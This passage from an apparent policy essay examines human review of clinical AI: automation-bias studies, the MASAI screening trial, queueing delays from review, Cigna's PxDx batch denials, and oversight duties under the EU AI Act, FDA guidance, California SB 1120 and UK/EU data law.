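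The heart-sound experiment supports the critique more strongly than its modest size suggests. Participants accepted about four in ten of the AI's errors in the last block, even though they worked in a quiet room on one simple question at a time and could replay each recording as often as they liked. However, they lacked other information a clinic would have, such as the patient's symptoms, which might have exposed some of the errors.

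The best evidence for clinician review comes from the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which included 105,934 women. Radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers than those doing the standard double reading, with 44% less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, some of which screening may have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial shows that people and a good AI can work well together in routine care, but it didn't test what the radiologists would have done if the AI had begun to fail.

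Radiologists also find cancers that AI would miss. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines what would happen if an AI cleared some mammograms without a radiologist. In one scenario, the AI would have cleared 223 women who had cancer, 141 of whom radiologists had recalled in usual reading. It would also have left radiologists 66 cancers to read that they had originally missed. Even if they found 70% of those with the AI in place, screening would still detect 95 fewer cancers overall.

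This is a strong argument for a second reading but a weaker one for having someone approve the AI's answer, because the 141 recalls came from ordinary readings. A radiologist who sees "clear" on the screen before she looks at the images might miss some of those cancers, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray study did.

Another defence of human review does not depend on reviewers catching errors. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. Someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome. For example, a patient with heart failure may prefer to stay on a drug that raises her potassium slightly, because without it she can't climb the stairs. Her clinician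 has to decide with her whether that benefit is worth the risk, even if the AI has made no error.

This is a good reason to keep clinicians in charge of such decisions, but not to expect them to catch a corrupted test result or a fault that appears only across hundreds of patients. The BMJ critique and this defence are compatible if hospitals and developers take responsibility for the faults they are better placed to find.

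### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Explanations of an AI's predictions have done worse in tests than their popularity suggests. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, which Bihorac describes, 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used recovered little of the loss. Clinicians can easily take such a display as a sign that the AI used those parts correctly.

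A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used a dermatology AI that explained its answers in plain language. Clinical training made people much less likely to be misled, but did not eliminate the problem. An explanation is most useful when it makes a claim the reviewer can check. In the myasthenia case, the AI's explanation cited a muscle test, and a doctor who looked for the result would have found none.

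The case for uncertainty displays rests more on argument than on evidence. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) propose warning clinicians when a patient differs greatly from those in the AI's training data. This is sensible, but they report no trial of whether clinicians then catch more errors. Such a warning also can't help when the AI is confidently wrong, for example because the record contains another patient's normal potassium result. The mock-jury studies show that people judge an AI less generously once they know its error rate. Doctors might react the same way, if the figure is current. The figure Schlicker's participants had, 96%, was badly out of date by the second block.

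The evidence that training helps reviewers catch errors is weaker than it may seem. All 44 doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the doctors might have done even worse without the course, although Ashoo takes the result to mean that it made no difference.

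The way people practise may matter more than what they learn about AI. Bihorac also describes a study of Chinese medical students in which one AI gave answers on request and another only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew both tools, 24.6% of the students who had started with the questioning AI solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those who had worked alone. The result comes from a single case, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students.

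Having reviewers give their own judgment before seeing the AI's has been tested most directly, and the results are disappointing. It did not help with the heart sounds. In the Stanford and Microsoft trial, physicians scored 82% when they gave their opinion first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. W. Michael Brode still recommends the practice in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, and it may help doctors keep their skills. It also seems to make a doctor look more careful to a jury. A hospital could therefore adopt it to protect its staff and wrongly assume it also protected patients.

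There is a better use for those first answers. If the software stores them, the hospital can track how often clinicians initially disagree with the AI, including the cases in which they later give in. Suppose that clinicians working alone are right a share a of the time, the AI is right a share r of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

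disagreement rate = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

The first answers of clinicians who are right 75% of the time would disagree with the AI's 30% of the time when the AI is 90% reliable, 45% when its reliability falls to 60%, and 75% when it is always wrong. The rise from 30% to 45% would be hard to miss in the 240 first answers that 24 people give in one block, although only six of the experiment's 48 participants mentioned the decline in the AI's reliability unprompted.

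The renewal clinic could have clinicians decide a random sample of requests before they see the system's orders. Doing this for every request would use up much of the time the automation saves. A rise in disagreement between the clinicians and the system would be a reason to investigate, and the clinic could then use planted cases with known answers to find out which of the two had changed.

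## What oversight costs in time, and when speed should win

Checking takes clinicians' time, and it can keep patients waiting much longer than the check itself takes. If a clinician spends two minutes on each request, a patient whose lisinopril renewal is behind 14 others waits half an hour for a decision.

A clinic that records only "review time" will miss most of the effects of a two-minute review. The clinic pays for those two minutes, but the patient also has to wait for the review. If the clinician interrupts another patient's appointment to do it, that patient gets less attention, and the clinician needs time to pick up where she left off. The delay may not harm a patient with ten days of tablets left, but it could harm one who ran out yesterday.

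### How long a case waits

Suppose one clinician completes 30 reviews an hour and the system escalates λ cases an hour to her. A new case has to wait for the cases ahead of it and then for its own review. If L cases are ahead of it on average, the mean time to a decision, in hours, is T = (L + 1)/30. Over a long period, the average number of cases in the queue also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one spends there, so L = λT. Putting the two together gives:

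T = 1/(30 − λ)

| Cases escalated an hour | Clinician's reviewing time in each hour | Mean time to a decision | One case in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 minutes | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 24 | 48 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 28 | 56 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 29 | 58 minutes | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 30 or more | All of it | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

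Escalating 28 cases instead of 24 takes eight more minutes of the clinician's time each hour and adds 600 minutes to the patients' combined waiting time. A clinic that sets its threshold by weighing each case separately overlooks this added waiting unless it counts the delay among the downsides of a review.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average and that review times vary widely around two minutes (strictly, they follow an exponential distribution). It also assumes that the clinician takes cases in order, never stops, and works long enough for the queue to settle. Some departures from these assumptions shorten the wait. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean at 28 cases an hour would be 16 minutes. A shift that starts with an empty queue will also end before the average reaches 30 minutes.

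Most departures from a steady flow of work lengthen the wait for review. Requests bunch together on Monday mornings, for example, and clinicians take breaks. If a clinician who reviews 30 cases an hour takes half an hour for lunch while 24 cases an hour arrive, 12 are waiting when she returns. The queue then shrinks by only six cases an hour, so she needs two hours to clear it.

The two-minute review is probably the weakest assumption, because escalation rules select the difficult cases. If those take two and a half minutes each, the reviewer can complete only 24 an hour. With 24 cases arriving each hour, the queue then grows without limit, whereas two-minute reviews would have meant ten-minute waits.

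By the same reasoning, the clinic needs at least five clinicians to review every request. Four can complete 120 requests an hour, which is also the average number that arrive. They can't work ahead during a quiet spell, and they have no spare capacity to make up the lost time later. With five clinicians, the mean time to a decision is about three minutes if they share one queue, and ten minutes if each has a separate queue of 24 requests an hour.

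### Interruptions, and drafts that take longer to read

In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) calls the effort of confirming, acknowledging or rejecting an AI's recommendations "verification work". When software flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, the clinician often has to check the data behind the flag, acknowledge it and record whether she agrees, even if she had already reached her own view. Ordinary productivity figures often leave this work out. Modi cites a study in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate. The article is a perspective piece, and the links it draws with burnout are associations. Interruptions also slow the queue, because thirty seconds spent finding her place again adds as much delay as thirty seconds added to the review.

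Researchers have looked hardest for time savings in answering patients' messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that message volume rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high, so clinicians often have to answer messages in the evening. Hospitals hoped that AI drafts would help, and in the timed experiment *Editing with AI*, doctors answered almost twice as fast when they edited a draft directly.

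Much of that gain disappears in live use. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed clinicians at a non-English-speaking hospital, who chose to start from the AI's draft for 58% of messages. They wrote faster when they kept much of the draft, but they spent longer reading before they acted, and total time in the inbox was about the same. The faster writing may also partly reflect easier messages, since clinicians are more likely to keep a draft when the question is simple.

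Other hospitals have had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts. In the live pilots, clinicians rarely used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians still felt less burdened. That relief is worth having, but a clinic that counts on AI drafts to free an hour a day for reviewing renewals may not get that hour.

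### Fewer readings without worse results

MASAI, the Swedish trial in which radiologists with AI found more breast cancers, is also the best evidence that a health service can cut human review substantially and safely. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, at least one radiologist read every scan, and software marked suspicious areas and gave a risk score that determined whether a second would read it, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Reading work fell by 44%. If that figure counts readings, each woman's scan was read about 1.12 times on average instead of twice, so about 12% of scans had a second reader.

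Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 82 interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, with AI and 93 without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading.

The interval-cancer figures do not fully support Lund University's announcement of "Fewer missed cancer cases". The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI may have made no difference to interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that the AI group's rate was no more than 20% higher, and the upper limit of 18% only just met that standard. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but these comparisons are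 descriptive. Sánchez adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. Some of the extra cancers detected may be of that kind.

Results elsewhere are similar, though the savings differ. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites a Danish programme where reading work fell by 33.5% and radiologists recalled 20.5% fewer women, while finding one more cancer per 1,000. In a Korean study, radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support, but only one radiologist read each mammogram, so there was no second reading to remove. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with the Korean study and another Swedish trial, but advises against using the pooled figure because the three studies addressed different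 questions.

MASAI could save so much reading time because Sweden already had two readers for each case. The renewal clinic has one, so a similar cut there would send out orders that nobody had read. The trial supports the narrower practice of giving every case one careful reader and using AI to decide which cases need another. In a statement quoted by AJMC, Gommers said that easing radiologists' workload might free them for other clinical tasks and so shorten patients' waits.

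### Reviews too short to be reviews

An organisation can also keep its queue short by having people sign without reading. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx, a system that the US health insurer Cigna uses to check claims. It compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis, and flags mismatches. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 took ten seconds. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

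At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Reviewing each of those for two minutes would have taken about 4,000 hours, and two months contain only about 1,460.

The 1.2-second figure is an average, so it doesn't show how long any doctor spent on a particular claim, but former employees said the doctors never opened the patients' files. Cigna called that description incorrect. It said the system is meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that denials come after the care, so they don't prevent anyone from getting treatment.

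Cost explains the speed of Cigna's denials. Former executives said an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a medical director review the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests than to review the claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials and save $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the saving seems to have depended on skipping it.

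When a review isn't worth the time it takes, the organisation still has to decide what happens without one. An insurer that pays claims without review bears the cost of its own mistakes, but if it denies them, patients bear that cost and can get a proper review only by appealing. Cigna expected 5% of them to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, and seven months after he had taken the test, an outside reviewer found it justified.

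In March 2025, a judge let part of the patients' lawsuit against Cigna proceed (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Courts assume at this stage that the facts in the complaint are true. On those facts, the judge wrote, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. The patients' plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge found that Cigna's reading, which would have let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", contradicted the plans' plain language.

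The judge dismissed one of the patients' claims, for unpaid benefits, but allowed them to amend it. Three patients, including the lead plaintiff, also lost the right to challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their insurance claims, and they offered no evidence in reply. In its answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' insurance claims had broken federal benefits law.

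The case is still far from a verdict. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August, says that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. It proposes that the two sides argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The existing schedule puts the trial in November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. The ruling shows how one judge would treat a 1.2-second review, but no trial has yet established what Cigna's doctors did.

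A time log can prove that nobody reviewed a case, since no one can read a patient's record in 1.2 seconds. But a longer time isn't proof of review, because a clinician can leave a record open without reading it. Rewarding speed makes the log even less useful. Managed Healthcare Executive reports an allegation by Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, that the company tracked how long doctors took to review claims and used speed to set raises and bonuses. Cigna said the scores were not for tracking individual doctors.

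### Designs that shorten the wait

Collecting the evidence in advance looks like the best trade-off for the renewal clinic. If the software puts the latest potassium result and any hospital letters next to the order, and this cuts the review from two minutes to 90 seconds, the clinician can complete 40 an hour. With 28 cases arriving an hour, the mean time to a decision falls from 30 minutes to five. But she then depends on the software's choice of evidence, and won't see a scanned letter on the screen if the software can't read it. The time saving isn't certain either. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the screen with the fewest unsafe approvals took reviewers about twice as long as the barest one.

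A short delay before every order goes out allows less checking than it seems to. At 120 orders an hour, a ten-minute delay means that about 20 orders are waiting at any moment, and the clinician can read only five of them before they go out, leaving the other 15 unread. The delay is more useful for stopping a fault, because if she finds one bad order she can hold all 20 at once, before any reach the pharmacy. Every patient waits ten minutes for that protection, which is acceptable for a renewal but far too long in an emergency.

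Batching protects the clinician's attention from interruptions. She might see patients for an hour and then review the 24 renewals that have built up. Patients wait about 55 minutes on average for a renewal instead of ten, which rarely matters if they have tablets left. The clinic would need to keep urgent requests out of the batch. It should also make her decide each renewal separately, because a button that signs the whole batch would recreate the practice that former Cigna employees described.

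Specialist reviewers may be faster and more accurate on their own cases, but dividing the work loses the advantage of a shared queue. If five clinicians each take a fifth of the 120 requests, with one handling heart medicines, another diabetes and so on, the mean time is ten minutes, compared with three for a shared queue. When the heart specialist goes on holiday, her queue stops. A clinic could have everyone share the routine cases and reserve the specialist for the few that need her, but someone would then have to identify those cases.

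Reviewing an AI's action afterwards avoids any delay, but the reviewer can't stop a mistake before it happens. This kind of review is suitable for booking an appointment, and probably for ordering moisturising cream, but not for ordering warfarin.

### When waiting is the greater danger

None of these designs is fast enough for every case, because the time available for checking depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, can kill within hours. The international Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines recommend giving antibiotics within an hour if the patient may be in shock. If there is no shock and sepsis is only possible, they allow up to three hours so that doctors can investigate first.

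Suppose an AI system orders antibiotics for suspected sepsis and a reviewer has to release each order. As in the escalation formula, p is the chance that the order is wrong, E is the harm a wrong order does, and q is the reviewer's catch rate. Let d be the harm that each hour of delay does to a patient who needs the drug. Holding the order for t hours prevents an expected harm of pqE and causes an expected harm of (1 − p)dt. Acting first is better when:

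t > pqE / ((1 − p)d)

With invented figures of p = 20%, q = 60%, E = 5 and d = 2, the limit is 22.5 minutes. The hospital should wait for the reviewer if her queue takes 10 minutes, but give the drug without her review if it takes 30. Counting the reviewer's time and the good orders she would wrongly block would lower the limit further.

Accuracy matters as much as the queue. If 80% of the orders were wrong, the limit would rise to six hours. Sánchez's review includes an outside test of a sepsis model already in use at hospitals, which scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, the model would rank the first higher 63% of the time. p can't be calculated from this score alone, because it also depends on how common sepsis is and where the hospital sets the alarm. But a system that weak is likely to raise many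 false alarms, and acting on them without review would mostly speed up unnecessary antibiotic treatment.

The argument for acting without review is strong where harm builds up quickly, the system is accurate, and its mistakes are mild or easy to correct. Medicine already allows this in some cases. An insulin pump adjusts the background dose every five minutes, and nobody could approve each change. In the Philadelphia trial, by contrast, a hard stop meant to protect patients delayed treatment that four of them needed.

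Some tests for diabetic eye disease also work without a specialist reading the images. In a trial with 900 people that Sánchez describes, one system detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The case for speed is stronger when the system finds disease than when it rules it out. If a false alarm leads to a referral, a specialist will probably correct it. A miss is more serious, because about 13 in 100 people with the disease would go home reassured, and no one would look at their images until the next screening.

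A hospital may also be causing the delay that it uses to justify removing the reviewer. In the sepsis example, reviewing first is right at 24 cases an hour and wrong at 28, although the patients and the drug are the same. A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the mean time at 28 cases an hour to under three minutes. Before a hospital removes the review, it should have to show that it could not reasonably have provided a faster one. A small hospital at three in the morning may be able to show that, but a large one in the middle of the day probably can't.

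Another difficulty is that the formula treats each order separately. If a software update makes the system misread one laboratory's results, every affected order is wrong in the same way, and nobody checks them before they take effect. A hospital that lets the system act before review needs a limit on how many orders the system can send in an hour, and someone watching who can stop it.

The argument for speed applies when delay injures the patient. It doesn't justify denying insurance claims faster, because a patient loses nothing if a denial arrives a day later. Patients do benefit from faster approvals, so an insurer could reasonably automate those while a doctor reads every proposed denial.

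Often only part of the action is urgent. A hospital could let the system release the first dose of an antibiotic after an automatic allergy check, and require a doctor to approve the rest of the course. The renewal clinic could send a patient who has run out of tablets a week's supply at once and hold the other 83 days for the clinician. This doesn't work for every medicine. A patient whose face has swollen on lisinopril shouldn't take another tablet, so the clinic would have to ask about swelling before it sent the week's supply, and keep the order on hold if the patient said yes or didn't answer.

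## What laws and regulators require of human intervention

The law sometimes limits a clinic's choice of which orders a person must check. Utah had to agree not to enforce some of its licensing rules before an AI system could renew prescriptions there. Other laws require particular forms of human involvement, and they differ in what a builder has to provide.

| Rule | A person who decides | Power to override | Stop control | Information for the reviewer | Record |
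|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not for clinical cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Logs for at least six months |
| US guidance on clinical decision support | A clinician, if the software is to avoid regulation as a device | Follows from her deciding | No | Yes, in detail | No |
| California's SB 1120 | A clinician, for denials, delays and changes | Follows from her deciding | No | The patient's own history | Regulators may inspect the tool |
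| Medicare Advantage (private Medicare plans) | A clinician, for denials | Follows from her deciding | No | The patient's own history | Nothing specific to AI |
| EU and UK data law | A person beforehand or, on request, afterwards | Yes | No | All the relevant data, in regulators' guidance | Evidence of real review, in regulators' guidance |

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as the triage of emergency patients. Article 14 applies to providers, which build the systems, and Article 26 to deployers, such as the hospitals that use them.

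Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Some guides are therefore out of date, including *The EU AI Act*, in which Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) tell hospitals to prepare for August 2026. They also cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready, so the extra time should help hospitals.

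Some systems will be exempt from the duties even after those dates. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Article 14 would not require such a system to have a stop control, even if a hospital installed it in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

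The first three paragraphs of *Article 14* of the amended Act, as published by the European Commission, require systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them, with oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build those measures in or specify them for the hospital to put in place. The measures must also address reasonably foreseeable misuse, which arguably includes a tired clinician signing orders without reading them.

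Article 14 does not require a person to approve each clinical case. It requires case-by-case confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A level A3 renewal system, which sends orders by itself, could therefore comply if its overseers had the powers listed in Article 14(4).

### What the duties mean for a prostate MRI system

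*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) applies these duties to a hypothetical hospital that uses AI to read prostate MRI scans. When the system is highly confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. A radiologist reads all other scans. The table combines features from the case study with the clauses of Article 14 and of the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the hospital's duties.

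| Clause | What people must be able to do, or the hospital must do | Feature in the MRI system |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's limits and detect malfunctions | Confidence scores, and random checks of cleared scans |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Training, with no specific feature proposed |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | A heatmap of the suspicious area |
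| 14(4)(d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | A control that sends a cleared scan to a radiologist, with a field for the reason |
| 14(4)(e) | Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt | A way to turn off automatic clearance and send scans to radiologists |
| 26(2) | Assign people with competence, training, authority and support | Staff who know both the AI and the prostate MRI workflow |
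| 26(5) | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use | A procedure for reporting a cluster of missed cancers |
| 26(6) | Keep the logs | The AI's decision, its confidence, the model version and any override |

No radiologist sees the scans that the system clears, so the override protects those patients only if something prompts a person to use it. Shojaei and colleagues suggest that MRI operators flag poor images, urologists and pathologists report results that contradict the AI, and radiologists read a random sample of cleared scans. The random sample matters most because a missed cancer may not cause symptoms for years.

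They also find it unclear whether oversight legally means verifying each output or making sure that the system as a whole is working. If radiologists had to verify every scan, the hospital would lose the time it hoped to save with AI triage, which was 12.5% of their workload in one study. Shojaei and colleagues prefer selective escalation with continuous monitoring. The Act supports that reading by requiring oversight to match the system's autonomy, but it doesn't say how much checking is enough.

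The requirement for "support" in Article 26(2) should matter to the renewal clinic. A clinician with 30 seconds for a two-minute review may have the training and authority to refuse an order, but it's hard to argue that she has the necessary support. Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 also requires, is a weaker protection. In the study by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors misled even the trained doctors.

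Article 26(5) requires a hospital to suspend the system once it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, even if it has not proved the risk or diagnosed the fault. After a serious incident, the hospital must also inform the provider immediately. Shojaei and colleagues advise staff not to attempt local fixes during the investigation and to preserve the scans, outputs and heatmaps. The stop control should therefore halt the system without erasing or altering anything.

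European medical-device law overlaps with much of the AI Act but puts most of the duties on manufacturers. It does not specifically require human oversight, though its general requirement for safety mechanisms could imply a power to override. In other respects it is stricter than the AI Act. For example, manufacturers must report a significant rise in minor incidents, such as heatmaps that gradually drift away from the tumours, while the AI Act has no equivalent requirement.

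This difference may soon matter more because the July amendment gives the European Commission until August 2027 to specify where device law gives equivalent protection, and the Commission can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act. It can limit the duties in Article 14 but not those in Article 26. The analysis by Shojaei and colleagues implies that the Commission would find it difficult to justify removing Article 14's override and stop requirements on the ground that device law already covers them.

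### The FDA and the clinician's chance to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't require a hospital to appoint an overseer for decision-support software. Instead, the clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that software must meet to avoid device regulation:

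1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations and does not replace or direct that judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

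FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, how the algorithm works, what data it was built on and how well it performed in studies. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted data. For a lisinopril renewal, the screen might show that the last potassium result is 14 months old and that the software could not read a scanned hospital letter.

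A renewal tool that only advises a clinician, at level A1, might meet all four criteria. The alert about lisinopril and spironolactone might also meet them, because FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples. A system that sends renewals itself fails the third criterion because it replaces the clinician's judgement. FDA also treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, although it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

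Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from data such as blood pressure and smoking, but it regulates the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

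Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA moved its discussion of urgency from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach. FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is "time-critical". A warning that sepsis may develop within the hour clearly qualifies, but a developer can't be sure whether a warning that gives the clinician until the next morning to respond does too.

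FDA's approach to urgent cases makes sense. It doesn't forbid fast software, but it expects the manufacturer to answer for safety when the clinician has no time to check. Its approach to slower decisions is more optimistic, because the criterion is whether the software is intended to enable review, not whether clinicians do the review. FDA says developers may need usability tests in some cases, but reviewers can still miss a problem when the screen shows them what they need, as some volunteers did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

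### Insurance denials

Rules on insurance denials come closest to requiring that a person decide each case. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to review requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history. The software may not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients, and the insurer must periodically review the software's performance.

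SB 1120 lets insurers automate approvals. Denials signed as quickly as those ProPublica reported at Cigna could not meet its standard, but the law sets no minimum time for a review. It also doesn't cover health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills directly, because federal law governs those plans.

Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers cover older and disabled Americans, must follow similar federal rules. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. Since 2024, plans have also had to base these decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) explained that year that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need rehabilitation, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.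 CMS later proposed AI-specific rules but left them out of its April 2025 final rule, so insurers using AI must follow the general rules.

Traditional Medicare seldom required approval in advance, but in January 2026 it began WISeR, a trial of prior authorisation for selected services in six states. Contractors can use AI to screen requests, but a licensed clinician must make any decision not to approve payment. The contractors earn a share of the spending they prevent. The clinicians therefore work for companies that gain from denials, which is a reason to check their decisions independently.

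### The right to human intervention in data law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, but they are narrower for health data. Refusing a patient a medicine she depends on would probably count as significant.

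When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has said these safeguards can't be token gestures, and quotes the European Data Protection Board's requirement that the reviewer have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

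The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards (*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Clinics gain less from the change than most organisations because they use health data. The ICO's draft guidance on the new law, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), lists special conditions for such sensitive data, based on explicit consent, a contract or legal authority.

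All these rules depend on what counts as "solely automated", which UK law now defines as having no meaningful human involvement in taking the decision. The test in ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether someone with the power, freedom and skill to change the outcome has real influence on it before it takes effect. So if a physician reads a refusal only after the patient has received it, the decision was still solely automated, and her review can serve only as a safeguard.

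The rules on automated decisions don't apply where there is a real approval gate, so organisations may be tempted to claim that a nominal reviewer is a real one. In 2019 the ICO said that reviewers must weigh the system's recommendation and consider all the available data and other factors. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

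The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to a company that supplies risk scores to an insurer, even if an employee of the insurer signs the denial.

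The UK test may soon carry more legal weight. The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, when Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described plans for a statutory code. Courts would have to take that code into account in relevant cases, which they don't have to do with ordinary guidance.

### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Green argues that requiring it anyway can make matters worse, because it gives a false sense of security, makes faulty algorithms look legitimate, and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the employee who signs off. A clinic, for example, could give a reviewer an override button and then blame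 her when an order harms someone.

One reply to Green is that a nominal reviewer doesn't satisfy the law, since the ICO's test requires real influence and Article 14 requires effective oversight. This addresses the case of a clinician who signs without reading, if a regulator finds out. It is a weaker answer to Green's main point, because a conscientious reviewer with full authority to reject the AI's answer can also fail, as the heart-sound experiment showed.

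Human intervention has value even when reviewers are poor at spotting errors, because a patient who contests a denial can supply facts that the system never had, such as a treatment she has already tried. This is a good reason for a right to appeal, but that right doesn't help a patient who receives the wrong tablets and doesn't know it.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review and approve that justification before adoption. Under the same rule, a hospital would have to test whether its clinicians catch the system's errors before relying on them to do so.

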